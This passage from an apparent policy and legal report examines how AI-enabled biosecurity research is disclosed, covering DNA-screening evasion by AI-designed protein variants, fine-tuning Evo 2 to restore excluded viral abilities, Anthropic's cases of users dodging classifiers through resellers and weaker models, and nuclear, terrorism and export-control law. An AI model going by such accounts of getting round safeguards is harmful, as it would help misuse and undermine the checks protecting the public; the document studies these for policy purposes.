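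The greater danger is that the result will falsely reassure people. The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, and developers have since released several generations of better ones. The paper warns against treating its result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better tools and more experienced users could all change the outcome. Since the method is public, another team can repeat the trial with current models, and the comparison would be more useful than the original result.

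### Delaying a paper until others can fix the problem

Computer security researchers have long withheld information for a different reason, which is to give someone time to repair a flaw. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues brought this practice to biology in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous toxin or pathogen. The team, led from Microsoft, wanted to know whether AI protein design tools could produce altered versions that the software would miss.

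In one study, researchers used publicly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many of the variants. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Before telling the public, the researchers told the people responsible for the screening software and worked with them on improvements. The updated programs caught about 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to work. The project began in October 2023, and a preprint came out in December 2024.

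The paper gives the finding, a general account of the method and the size of the remaining gap. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and code. It sorts the material by hazard, and people who want access must say who they are and how they intend to use it. A committee of experts reviews the requests, and successful applicants sign an agreement governing use of the material. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of its usual requirement that authors share their data openly. The terms also allow for the release of material that is no longer hazardous.

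Of these disclosure decisions, this one has the clearest benefit, because the delay ended in a repair that the team could measure. But the 97% refers to variants that a computer predicts would work, and the prediction could be wrong in either direction. An attacker can also learn from the finding that about 3% still get through, though not which ones. The approach requires someone who can fix the flaw in a reasonable time, and nobody could have patched the general idea that Urbina and colleagues disclosed.

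### Leaving data out of a model

A developer can also leave information out of a model's training data. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences much as a chatbot is trained on text. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. They published almost everything else, including the training data, code and weights. They reported that the model did poorly on the excluded viruses, as they had intended.

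This reverses the usual pattern, in which a team describes a system but does not release it. It lets scientists reproduce the work in full and relies for safety on what was left out of the training data. In the later paper *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* (2025), King, Driscoll and colleagues used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and that had remained in the data. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Doctors may one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics.

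The experiment supports the exclusion in one respect, since scientists still got a useful tool. It also showed that a model could design a whole working virus of a permitted kind, which made it much more important that the exclusion keep the model from designing other kinds.

Black, Hanke and colleagues tested this in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025). They gave Evo 2 further training on some of the viruses its developers had left out, which partly restored the missing abilities. The restored performance was modest, and predicting features of a virus is far less than designing one, but the study is a rare direct test of a decision to withhold. Once the weights are public, the developers cannot stop anyone from adding what they left out. A proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels would instead control access to the most hazardous data.

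### Five cases from inside a company

Studies and trials use volunteers and test questions, whereas AI companies can see what real users ask. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, gives details of five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

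The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research was meant to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request led Anthropic to a reseller that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

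In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this subject on stronger models, so the researcher did all of the work on two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judged that these models had mostly given clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the research was about weakening the virus. The last two researchers were working on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, and the classifiers let most of their requests through.

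Some of the coverage simplified the cases. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* fits the first case reasonably well, but in the third, fourth and fifth, the models did much of what the researchers wanted before Anthropic acted against the accounts.

Anthropic wrote that it was withholding the names of institutions, countries, and specific biological agents and techniques. It applied this rule unevenly. The report names chikungunya and identifies the bird flu virus as an H5 strain, but describes the toxin and the virus in the fifth case only by type. The company quoted almost nothing from the conversations.

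Anthropic withheld details of agents and techniques because they might help someone copy the work, which is an information hazard. It withheld names out of fairness to the people involved, who were working scientists. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm, and identifying them could put them in danger. But the names and institutions are what an outsider would most need to judge the cases.

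A company can disclose much more when it is confident that it has caught a wrongdoer, as the rest of the same report shows. For a network of fake dating apps, Anthropic listed web domains, a network address and the names of the apps, which other companies can look up and block. The biology chapter has nothing similar, but Anthropic gave its findings on the reseller to government authorities and other affected AI companies, so some outsiders may be able to check that case.

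### The dispute over what the cases showed

Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed the report before its release. He told The New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic's own claims were much weaker. Readers cannot tell whether Weber drew a stronger conclusion from the same evidence or knew something that the public does not.

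Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, took nearly the opposite view. He told *Science* that many, and perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to a summary in Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Scientists often take mutations that already exist in nature and study their effects in a suitable virus or a harmless imitation of one. This can reveal how a virus causes disease without creating a more dangerous one.

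Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. According to Wain-Hobson, a virologist who collected the reactions in an essay for the group Biosafety Now, Koblentz would want to see a researcher's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and evidence that the country has an active programme. Anthropic had withheld most of this information or the names needed to look it up.

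Wain-Hobson found the academics too relaxed because the researchers in all five cases had tried to hide who they were and get around the controls, which he said conscientious scientists do not do. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it is weaker than it sounds because Anthropic does not serve the regions where these people worked. A scientist there with an innocent project would also have had to disguise the connection to use Claude. The fifth case is more troubling because the researcher also asked Claude to keep the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports, though this could have an innocent explanation, such as protecting unpublished results.

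The experts also disagreed about how much the AI had contributed. Marc Eloit, a retired Institut Pasteur virologist, thought scientists could have managed without AI in every example he saw, but that it put the methods within reach of more people. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, did not think current chatbots had fundamentally changed the threat, but thought specialised biological models might. These are opinions, and the published cases are not enough to settle them. Anthropic gave an estimate of how much its models had helped in the bird flu case, but readers would need the conversations to check it.

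Readers also cannot tell how typical the five cases are, because Anthropic selected them as illustrations. In a separate search covering 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concluded from the five cases that classifiers cannot reliably recognise intent and that companies should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. Both conclusions may well be right, but Anthropic was already adopting the second as policy for its own products, and it kept the evidence for that policy inside the company. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified", which is largely true of this chapter.

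Publication still did some good by showing governments that scientists in closed regions want American models enough to evade the controls, and that banning a reseller may stop it for only a few days. Both points hold whether or not the scientists were working on weapons.

### Who decides, and whether withholding works

Research teams have made similar choices about what to publish, though they follow no common rule. All published their main findings, and most described their methods but said little about exactly how people got past safeguards. They almost always withheld the conversations with models, as well as the questions from the more sensitive tests. They differed most in how they shared working artefacts such as models and code. Arc released a whole model, Active Site posted its analysis code, and the Microsoft team required people to apply for access to its sensitive code.

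Researchers and companies mainly made these choices. Active Site's advisory board had to authorise publication, and *Science* had to agree to the restrictions on data. Some decisions rest with one person. Dance reported in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared some alarming chatbot conversations with The New York Times but withheld others he felt were too dangerous. No public account of these cases mentions a government order to withhold anything. Congressman Greg Casar complained to Common Dreams that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". It likewise relies on them to decide what the public learns.

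There is little evidence on whether withholding works. The participants who found test questions online show that secrecy protects a test's validity, but not that it prevents attacks. The further training of Evo 2 showed that a gap in an open model can be partly filled. No comparable test of the redacted papers is publicly known. A team could run one by giving some readers the published version and others the full version, then comparing how well they do on a harmless substitute task. The difference would be a rough estimate of Δp, the increase in an attacker's chance of success if the full version were published. It would also show whether a redaction protects anyone or only makes the paper harder to check.

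## Laws against communicating weapons knowledge, and free speech

The researchers and companies in these cases decided for themselves what to withhold, but some laws take that decision away from them. The strictest is a US law that covers only nuclear information. Most studies of AI and weapons concern biology, where the law leaves much more of the decision to researchers.

### Secret from the start

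In the United States, nuclear weapons information can be secret before any official has seen it, because it belongs to a legal category called restricted data. Most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Congress created the restricted data category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the 1954 Act, which is still in force. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category includes all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, as well as information about producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and using it to produce energy.

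The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who produced the information or how. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On this reading, a student who works out a weapon design from library books has created Restricted Data. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, information leaves the category when the government decides that people can publish it "without undue risk to the common defense and security" and declassifies it.

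Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, someone who communicates restricted data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used in one of those ways faces up to ten years. Scientists have more to fear from the ten-year offence, because it requires no hostile motive and the foreign nation could be an ally. Acquiring the data is a crime only for someone with the intent required for the life sentence, so an author runs a greater legal risk than a reader.

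A separate offence in the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, covers current and former federal employees, members of the armed forces, contractors and their staff. They commit it if they knowingly pass restricted data to an unauthorised person and have reason to know both that the data is restricted and that the person is unauthorised. The offence does not require them to expect any harm. The penalty is only a fine of up to $12,500, but the wording is broad. It could reach a retired weapons scientist whom a university hires to grade a model's answers. It also appears to reach an AI company that has a contract with any federal agency.

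### The hydrogen bomb article

The leading case on restricted data arose from an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, after interviewing scientists and Department of Energy staff and reading public sources. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy did not protect the country.

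In February 1979 the managing editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. The department replied that much of the article was restricted data. Officials warned the editors twice that publication would help other nations get the bomb, and offered to help rewrite the sensitive passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

The defendants argued that everything in the article was already public. The government admitted that some of it was, but said the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had published together before. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government in a sworn statement. The judge agreed in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) that the article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb and that he could not find in the public realm. He thought that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed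 skill to recognise which ones mattered.

Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and so get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not regard it as a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb requires a large industry and many scientists. His example of a blind alley came from the 1930s, when French physicists overlooked a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction and no other physicist noticed for about a year.

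In terms of the formula for weighing publication, Warren described few capable readers and an enormous harm. He never estimated how much the article would raise the chance of that harm. Instead he relied on what he called the "disparity of risk", meaning that a court can later correct a mistake that silences a magazine but not one that leads to a nuclear war. This argument is too broad, because it would justify suppressing almost anything with a remote connection to catastrophe.

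Warren had a better argument, which was that the government would let most of the article appear and the public did not need the technical details to debate nuclear secrecy. Research teams reason similarly when they publish a finding about AI but withhold the model's answers. But Morland was claiming that an outsider could find the secret, and he could hardly prove that without showing what he had found.

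Before ruling, Warren offered the two sides mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The idea of settling out of court came from the Federation of American Scientists, which had warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The parties did not agree to mediate, and on 26 March Warren issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a full trial. According to the encyclopaedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive*, it barred the defendants from disclosing anything in the article that the Secretary of Energy designated as restricted data, so the government decided how much of the article the order covered.

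### How the case ended

The magazine asked for a quick appeal. In June, one appeals judge refused part of the request and left the hearing set for 10 September, according to the Supreme Court opinion republished by Leagle (1979). The Supreme Court declined to intervene.

Other newspapers published the information before the appeals court could rule, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The best-known disclosure came in September, when a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government then abandoned its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is a bare dismissal dated 1 October, and Morland's article ran in the November issue. Independent experts argued that the article contained no "secret" to building the bomb, according to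 *The Secret That Exploded*.

The ruling has little formal weight because it was a preliminary decision by a trial court, which does not bind other courts, and no appeals court decided whether Warren was right. It is still the closest precedent for anyone who assembles a weapon design from public sources, because so few similar cases exist. The government can cite it to argue that a new combination of public facts may be restricted data and that printing it in a magazine counts as communicating it. A publisher can reply that the injunction delayed publication by only about six months and failed as soon as someone outside the case decided to publish.

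The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress may make a private person's own ideas secret from the moment they are conceived. A government lawyer might prefer to avoid a ruling, since a loss could invalidate the whole "born secret" doctrine.

### Model outputs and model weights

A language model combines scattered public facts, as Morland did, but on a large scale. Princeton researchers Kylie Zhang (not the Zhang who led the novice study) and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act may therefore apply to AI. They write that a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating restricted data, and they see a "high chance" of liability even when the model used only public sources.

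Zhang and Henderson extend the argument to model weights. When a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards and retrieve whatever nuclear information the weights contain. The weights themselves might then be restricted data as soon as training puts the information in them. A developer that keeps its weights private can filter the model's outputs, so perhaps only the outputs would be restricted data.

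They also think the government could show the necessary state of mind. In their reading, once Warren had found the information harmful, he assumed that the magazine had reason to believe it would do harm. AI companies have made this state of mind even easier to show by warning publicly that their models may pose CBRN risks.

A "high chance" of liability seems too strong. The Act requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and a general warning about future models falls well short of that. Warren's finding also had more support than Zhang and Henderson suggest, because officials had told the editors exactly what harm they expected. A developer or scientist who had received no such warning would have a better defence. It is also unclear whether the developer, the user who wrote the question, or both are communicating when a model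 answers. No court is known to have treated model weights as restricted data.

The law is somewhat clearer for a scientist who wants to quote a model's answer about nuclear weapons in a paper. Publishing the answer is the scientist's own act of communication, regardless of who is responsible for the model's output to its user. The fact that anyone could get the same answer from the model is not a complete defence, because a leak does not declassify information. Wide availability would still help the scientist argue that the paper added no danger.

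The scientist may be unable to tell whether the answer is restricted data. Experts with security clearances are best able to judge, but the law may forbid them to confirm it. An answer may also be wrong, and it is unsettled whether a faulty design counts as information about "the design" of a weapon. Marking the answers right or wrong makes a paper more hazardous, and it also increases the legal risk.

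Asking the Department of Energy for advice also carries a legal risk. *The Progressive* did so, and the reply gave the government evidence of what the editors knew. A careful team that asks could therefore be in a worse legal position than one that never did. Zhang and Henderson recommend a clear process for nuclear evaluations, which could reduce this problem if it protected the people who used it. They also note that the federal Act may override state laws on nuclear information. In any case, a state that exempted scientific papers from its own AI law would not protect their authors from a federal charge.

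### Offences that depend on intent or purpose

Outside the nuclear field, liability under American criminal law depends mostly on why someone shared information or kept a dangerous material, whereas under British terrorism law it depends first on the information itself and then on whether the person has an excuse.

| Provision | What it covers | State of mind | Research wording | Longest prison term |
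|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, restricted data (US) | Communicating nuclear weapons information | Intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe the data will do so | None in the offence | Life, or ten years for "reason to believe" |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) (US) | Teaching or distributing information on making or using a weapon of mass destruction | Intent that it serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient plans one | None | 20 years |
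| 18 U.S.C. 175 (US) | Making, acquiring or keeping a biological agent or toxin as a weapon, or helping a state or group do so | Knowledge, and a purpose that is not peaceful | "Bona fide research" | Life |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 (UK) | Collecting, possessing or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | No terrorist purpose needed | Academic research and journalism | 15 years |

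The second of these laws grew out of the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Within hours, someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). The Senate soon passed a ban on bomb-making instructions, but a version took four years to become law, partly because of worries about free speech.

The offence, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, has two branches. One covers distributing information to anyone with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence. The other covers giving information to someone while "knowing that such person intends" to use it for such a crime. PolicyRisk's *Unlawful Acts*, an online copy of the statute, had the same wording in April 2026. The information need only concern, "in part", the manufacture or use of a weapon of mass destruction, a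 category that includes chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

An honest scientific paper falls outside both branches. Its authors do not intend a crime, and although they may suspect that some readers are dangerous, they do not know that any particular reader is. The Senate's 1995 version was broader because it would have punished someone who knew that the information would be used for a crime, with no reference to a particular recipient's intent. Under the narrower law, scientists face legal risk mainly after publication. If a stranger describes a planned attack and asks a scientist for missing details, providing them would be a crime. It would also be a crime for someone running a tiered access scheme to give the information to an applicant they know is planning an attack.

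The biological weapons statute mostly concerns materials. It covers biological agents, toxins and delivery systems, according to PolicyRisk's *Prohibitions with Respect to Biological Weapons*, updated in September 2026. A person may not have them for anything other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". Possessing a type or quantity that no such purpose reasonably justifies is a lesser crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, which created the statute, states that Congress did not intend to restrict peaceful research.

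This wording exempts research but does little to protect publication. A team that only questions a chatbot has no pathogen to justify having. The law could apply to a publication mainly through its ban on knowingly assisting a foreign state or an organisation to obtain a biological weapon, and an ordinary paper is not knowing assistance. The section does not define "bona fide research". In a case like those Anthropic described in September, a court would have to decide whether laboratory work had a peaceful purpose, a question on which the experts who read Anthropic's report disagreed.

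### The British offence and its academic excuse

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism". Since 2019 it has also been a crime to view such information online. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the prosecution must show that the accused knew what kind of information they had, but not that they had a terrorist purpose.

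The accused has a defence if they had a reasonable excuse. In 2019 Parliament added wording that says a reasonable excuse includes acting for the purposes of academic research or work as a journalist, and this wording was still in force in May 2024. Once the accused has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt under another section of the Act.

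The excuse helps a university team that keeps a model's answers about pathogens on a laptop. It may not cover the many evaluators who work elsewhere, such as an AI company's safety staff or independent testers, because the Act does not define academic research. They could still argue that they had a reasonable excuse, since the list of excuses is open-ended, but they would have to persuade a court without the explicit wording that a university scientist can cite.

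Each reader also needs their own excuse. If a paper's appendix contains information useful to terrorists, the authors' academic purpose does not protect a curious member of the public who downloads it.

Section 58 gives academics an express excuse for holding dangerous material, but publishing it falls under section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which has no academic excuse. Section 2 applies to people who circulate a terrorist publication intending to encourage or assist terrorism, or being reckless about doing so. Academics who publish must rely on the definition of a terrorist publication. Information useful to terrorists brings a paper within that definition only if some readers are likely to understand that it is there wholly or mainly to help terrorists, and few people would read a scientific paper that way.

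### What the First Amendment allows

American statutes must also satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed prior restraints in very few cases, such as to stop publication of the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

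In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met that standard. He said the Pentagon Papers case was different because the documents were historical, the government had not shown a real danger, and no specific statute had forbidden their publication.

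A modern court could easily disagree with his conclusion. An article that might bring some country's bomb forward by an unknown number of years is dangerous, but the damage is not immediate in the way that sinking a troop ship is. A publisher who defeats an injunction may still face prosecution, because several justices left that possibility open in 1971.

Under the incitement rule in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating crime only if they mean to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. This rule fits scientific papers badly because they explain things and do not advocate crime. The Congressional Research Service found that lower courts had declined to apply the rule when defendants taught criminal techniques for a specific crime. One defendant had taught members of a group to make bombs for a civil disorder they expected.

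*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) applied this reasoning to a published book. A contract killer had followed a murder manual, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed, largely because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help criminals. The court added that the First Amendment might well protect a publisher that could merely foresee someone misusing its information. The parties settled before a jury could apply the rule.

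This protection matters because every study of AI and weapons involves some foreseeable misuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the government may not ban speech merely because it increases the chance of a crime "at some indefinite future time". The formula for weighing publication counts that increase as the harm, so the Constitution could protect a paper expected to do more harm than good. But the case concerned computer-generated images, and nobody knows how firmly the Court would hold to this principle if the crime could kill a million people.

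Scientific information counts as speech even when it is technical. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech when it struck down a Vermont law restricting the use of doctors' prescription records in marketing. A law that singles out speech for its content must normally serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Preventing mass murder is a compelling interest, but the government would find it harder to show that it needed to ban a whole paper when removing a page might have been enough.

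Computer code has some protection too. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export licences for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a panel of another appeals court had gone further and found the licence system to be a prior restraint. That court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion has no authority.

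Neither case settles the status of model weights, which are lists of billions of numbers that nobody can read the way people read source code. A court might treat weights as information or as a machine made of numbers. Working artefacts such as weights therefore have the least certain protection of the five levels of detail.

### Article 10

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights is the main protection for free speech in Britain and most of Europe. It covers the right to receive and impart information and ideas. A government may restrict this right if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a listed aim such as national security or preventing crime, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Courts interpret "necessary" here as requiring a pressing need and a proportionate response.

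Article 10 does not ban prior restraints, but the European Court of Human Rights examines them with particular care. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), two newspapers challenged orders that stopped them from printing material from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. The court accepted the early orders but found that keeping them in place after the book was published in the United States violated Article 10, because the information was no longer secret.

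A scientist quoting a public chatbot could make a similar argument, but it would be weaker than the newspapers' argument. Once a spy's memoirs are on sale, another copy reveals little, but a model may give a useful answer only after many attempts and among many wrong ones. A paper that prints the right answer saves an attacker the search. Warren made much the same point about Morland's skill in choosing his facts. Proportionality lets a court account for this difference by allowing the paper to be published without the answer.

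### Two papers compared

Suppose a university team asks a commercial model 200 questions about nuclear weapons. The team's first paper names the model, describes the subjects in general terms, and reports that the model answered 40% of the questions correctly.

None of these laws should prevent that paper's publication. The score is information about the model, so treating it as weapons data would greatly stretch the definition of restricted data. The paper explains nothing about making a weapon, and its authors have no criminal intent and no biological material. A court would probably strike down an order against publishing the score. The team's stored files are a greater legal risk than its paper. If some of the answers are restricted data, sending them to a colleague could count as communicating them under the Atomic Energy Act. In Britain, the team might need the academic excuse to keep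 the answers.

The second paper prints the model's long answer setting out a weapon design, along with a note in which a retired weapons scientist confirms that the design is sound. If the design has not been declassified, it is probably restricted data, even though a machine produced it from public sources. The note makes the team's position worse because it gives them reason to take the design seriously. It could also expose the scientist to the separate offence for people with government ties, because confirming a design may itself reveal restricted data.

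The government could ask for an injunction and would cite *The Progressive*. The team could reply that a single 1979 case about a magazine is not binding, that anyone can ask the model the same questions, and that a university paper would not cause immediate damage. The outcome is uncertain. The team would be in a much stronger legal position if it published a score instead of the model's answer, and its finding would lose little. A prosecution under 842(p) would fail for lack of intent. In Britain, the team could keep the answer for research, but to print it they would need to rely on the narrow definition of a terrorist publication and on Article 10.

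American law would treat the second paper almost completely differently if it were about a pathogen. No category like restricted data covers biological information, so a private scientist's unclassified paper would not be secret from birth, however dangerous it was. The laws described here would leave its honest authors free to publish a full protocol written by a model. This difference in treatment does not match the danger very well, because the most likely user of a hydrogen bomb design is a state with a large nuclear programme, whereas a small group might be able to use a biological design. The difference exists mainly because Congress wrote the nuclear rule at the start of the Cold War, when the government had produced nearly all of the knowledge it wanted to protect.

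## The exemption for published and fundamental research in export control

Export control applies to biological information that no secrecy law covers. It also has the oldest working exemption for publications in this field, which American researchers have relied on since the 1980s. Under these rules, a scientist can often publish a dangerous result without a licence but may need one to show the same result privately to a trusted colleague from abroad.

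### How a conversation becomes an export

Two American agencies run most of the system. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, including biological agents modified for military use. Both sets of rules control goods and the knowledge needed to make them, known in the EAR as "technology".

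Information is technology in this sense only if it is necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. For many controls, it must also be peculiarly responsible for the feature that makes the item controlled. Most information about a dangerous agent, such as a general account of how a virus spreads, does not qualify. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives proprietary information about producing ricin or the 1918 influenza virus as an example of what would qualify.

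Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a person exports technology by sending it out of the country or by releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The second kind, called a "deemed export", counts as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* covers spoken and written exchanges and letting someone inspect an item that reveals the technology. An American who explains a controlled method to a Canadian colleague in the United States has therefore exported it to Canada, unless the colleague is a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

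The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require no licence to export certain biological technologies to countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological proliferation. A researcher may therefore need no licence to discuss such technology with a Canadian colleague, but may need one to discuss it with a colleague from Singapore, which is not a member. A wilful violation of the EAR can bring up to 20 years in prison.

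### The policy of 1985

The American exemption grew out of a Cold War dispute over whether Soviet intelligence was exploiting open universities. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, concluded that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

President Reagan adopted a policy in line with this finding in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the information, and agencies must consider classification before they award a grant. Under the directive, fundamental research includes basic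 and applied research but not industrial development.

The directive protects less than its reputation suggests. It applies only to federally funded research, and it allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon pointed to a loophole in the text. Export control rests on a statute, so researchers have to look to the regulations for protection from it.

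Later administrations nevertheless kept the policy. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed it in November 2001, and the Congressional Research Service (2006) described it as current federal policy. In 2010 the Defense Department told the military departments not to restrict the results of fundamental research except in limited cases, according to UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide for universities and companies that work together. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) promises to strengthen export controls and remove outdated ones. It also calls for automated security vetting of research proposals, so researchers may face closer scrutiny even if they can still publish openly.

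### What counts as published

The EAR exclude published information. Under the August 2026 version of the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough, as is making it available in a library, at an open conference or through a subscription that anyone can buy.

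The exclusion applies even before publication, so authors may send a manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, or to researchers conducting fundamental research, if they intend the material to become public once a journal accepts it. Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) explained that a scientist who sends a paper to a foreign journal needs no licence because the transaction itself makes the work public.

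The test does not depend on how dangerous the information is, so no official has to approve a paper as safe. But the government still controls two kinds of working artefact after publication. These are some encryption software and files posted online that a machine can use directly to produce a firearm, though not books about gunsmithing. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for biological design software or model weights without waiting for Congress, although it is unsettled whether weights are protected speech.

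### How a restriction ends the exemption

A second exclusion covers unpublished research results. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* places them outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. Both companies and universities can use this exclusion. The ITAR version is for universities, and Oklahoma State University warns its researchers that they lose it if they accept restrictions on publishing.

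The reason for a restriction often matters more than its length:

- A sponsor may review a paper to protect patent rights, if the delay is temporary, or to remove confidential information that it supplied.
- If the sponsor may also decide to withhold the results, the work no longer qualifies, according to guidance from the University of California.
- A team can lose the exclusion by accepting limits on its members' citizenship, as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff.
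- A team that volunteers for government review keeps the exclusion for whatever it releases in line with that review.
- When every restriction on publication has expired, the exclusion returns.

Oddly, these distinctions mean that the law treats a review of AI research for information hazards more strictly than a review for commercial secrets. Suppose an AI company gives a university early access to a model and asks to see the paper before publication. If the company only checks for its own trade secrets, the research is still fundamental. If it can also hold back results because they might help someone make a weapon, the university has accepted a restriction and may lose the exclusion.

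Researchers can also lose the exclusion if, out of caution, they decide to restrict some of the technology in their results, which then becomes subject to the EAR. The rule applies to each piece of information separately, so withholding an appendix does not bring the published paper under control. The exclusion also does not cover controlled technology that a team receives as an input to its research.

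The Bureau of Industry and Security has confirmed that the exclusion applies even to work with organisations on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements, if the collaboration stays within fundamental research.

### Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union's current dual-use regulation, adopted in 2021, controls technology that leaves the EU, so it has no general equivalent of the deemed export. Notes to its control list exempt information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". Information is in the public domain when it is already available without restrictions on its further spread. Basic scientific research is work done principally to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and not aimed mainly at a practical goal.

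The European exemption for research depends on the purpose of the work. It is narrower than the American one in that it excludes applied research, even if the team publishes everything, but wider in that basic research does not lose the exemption merely because a team withholds some results. The exemption is little help to people who test whether AI models could assist an attacker, because their goal is practical.

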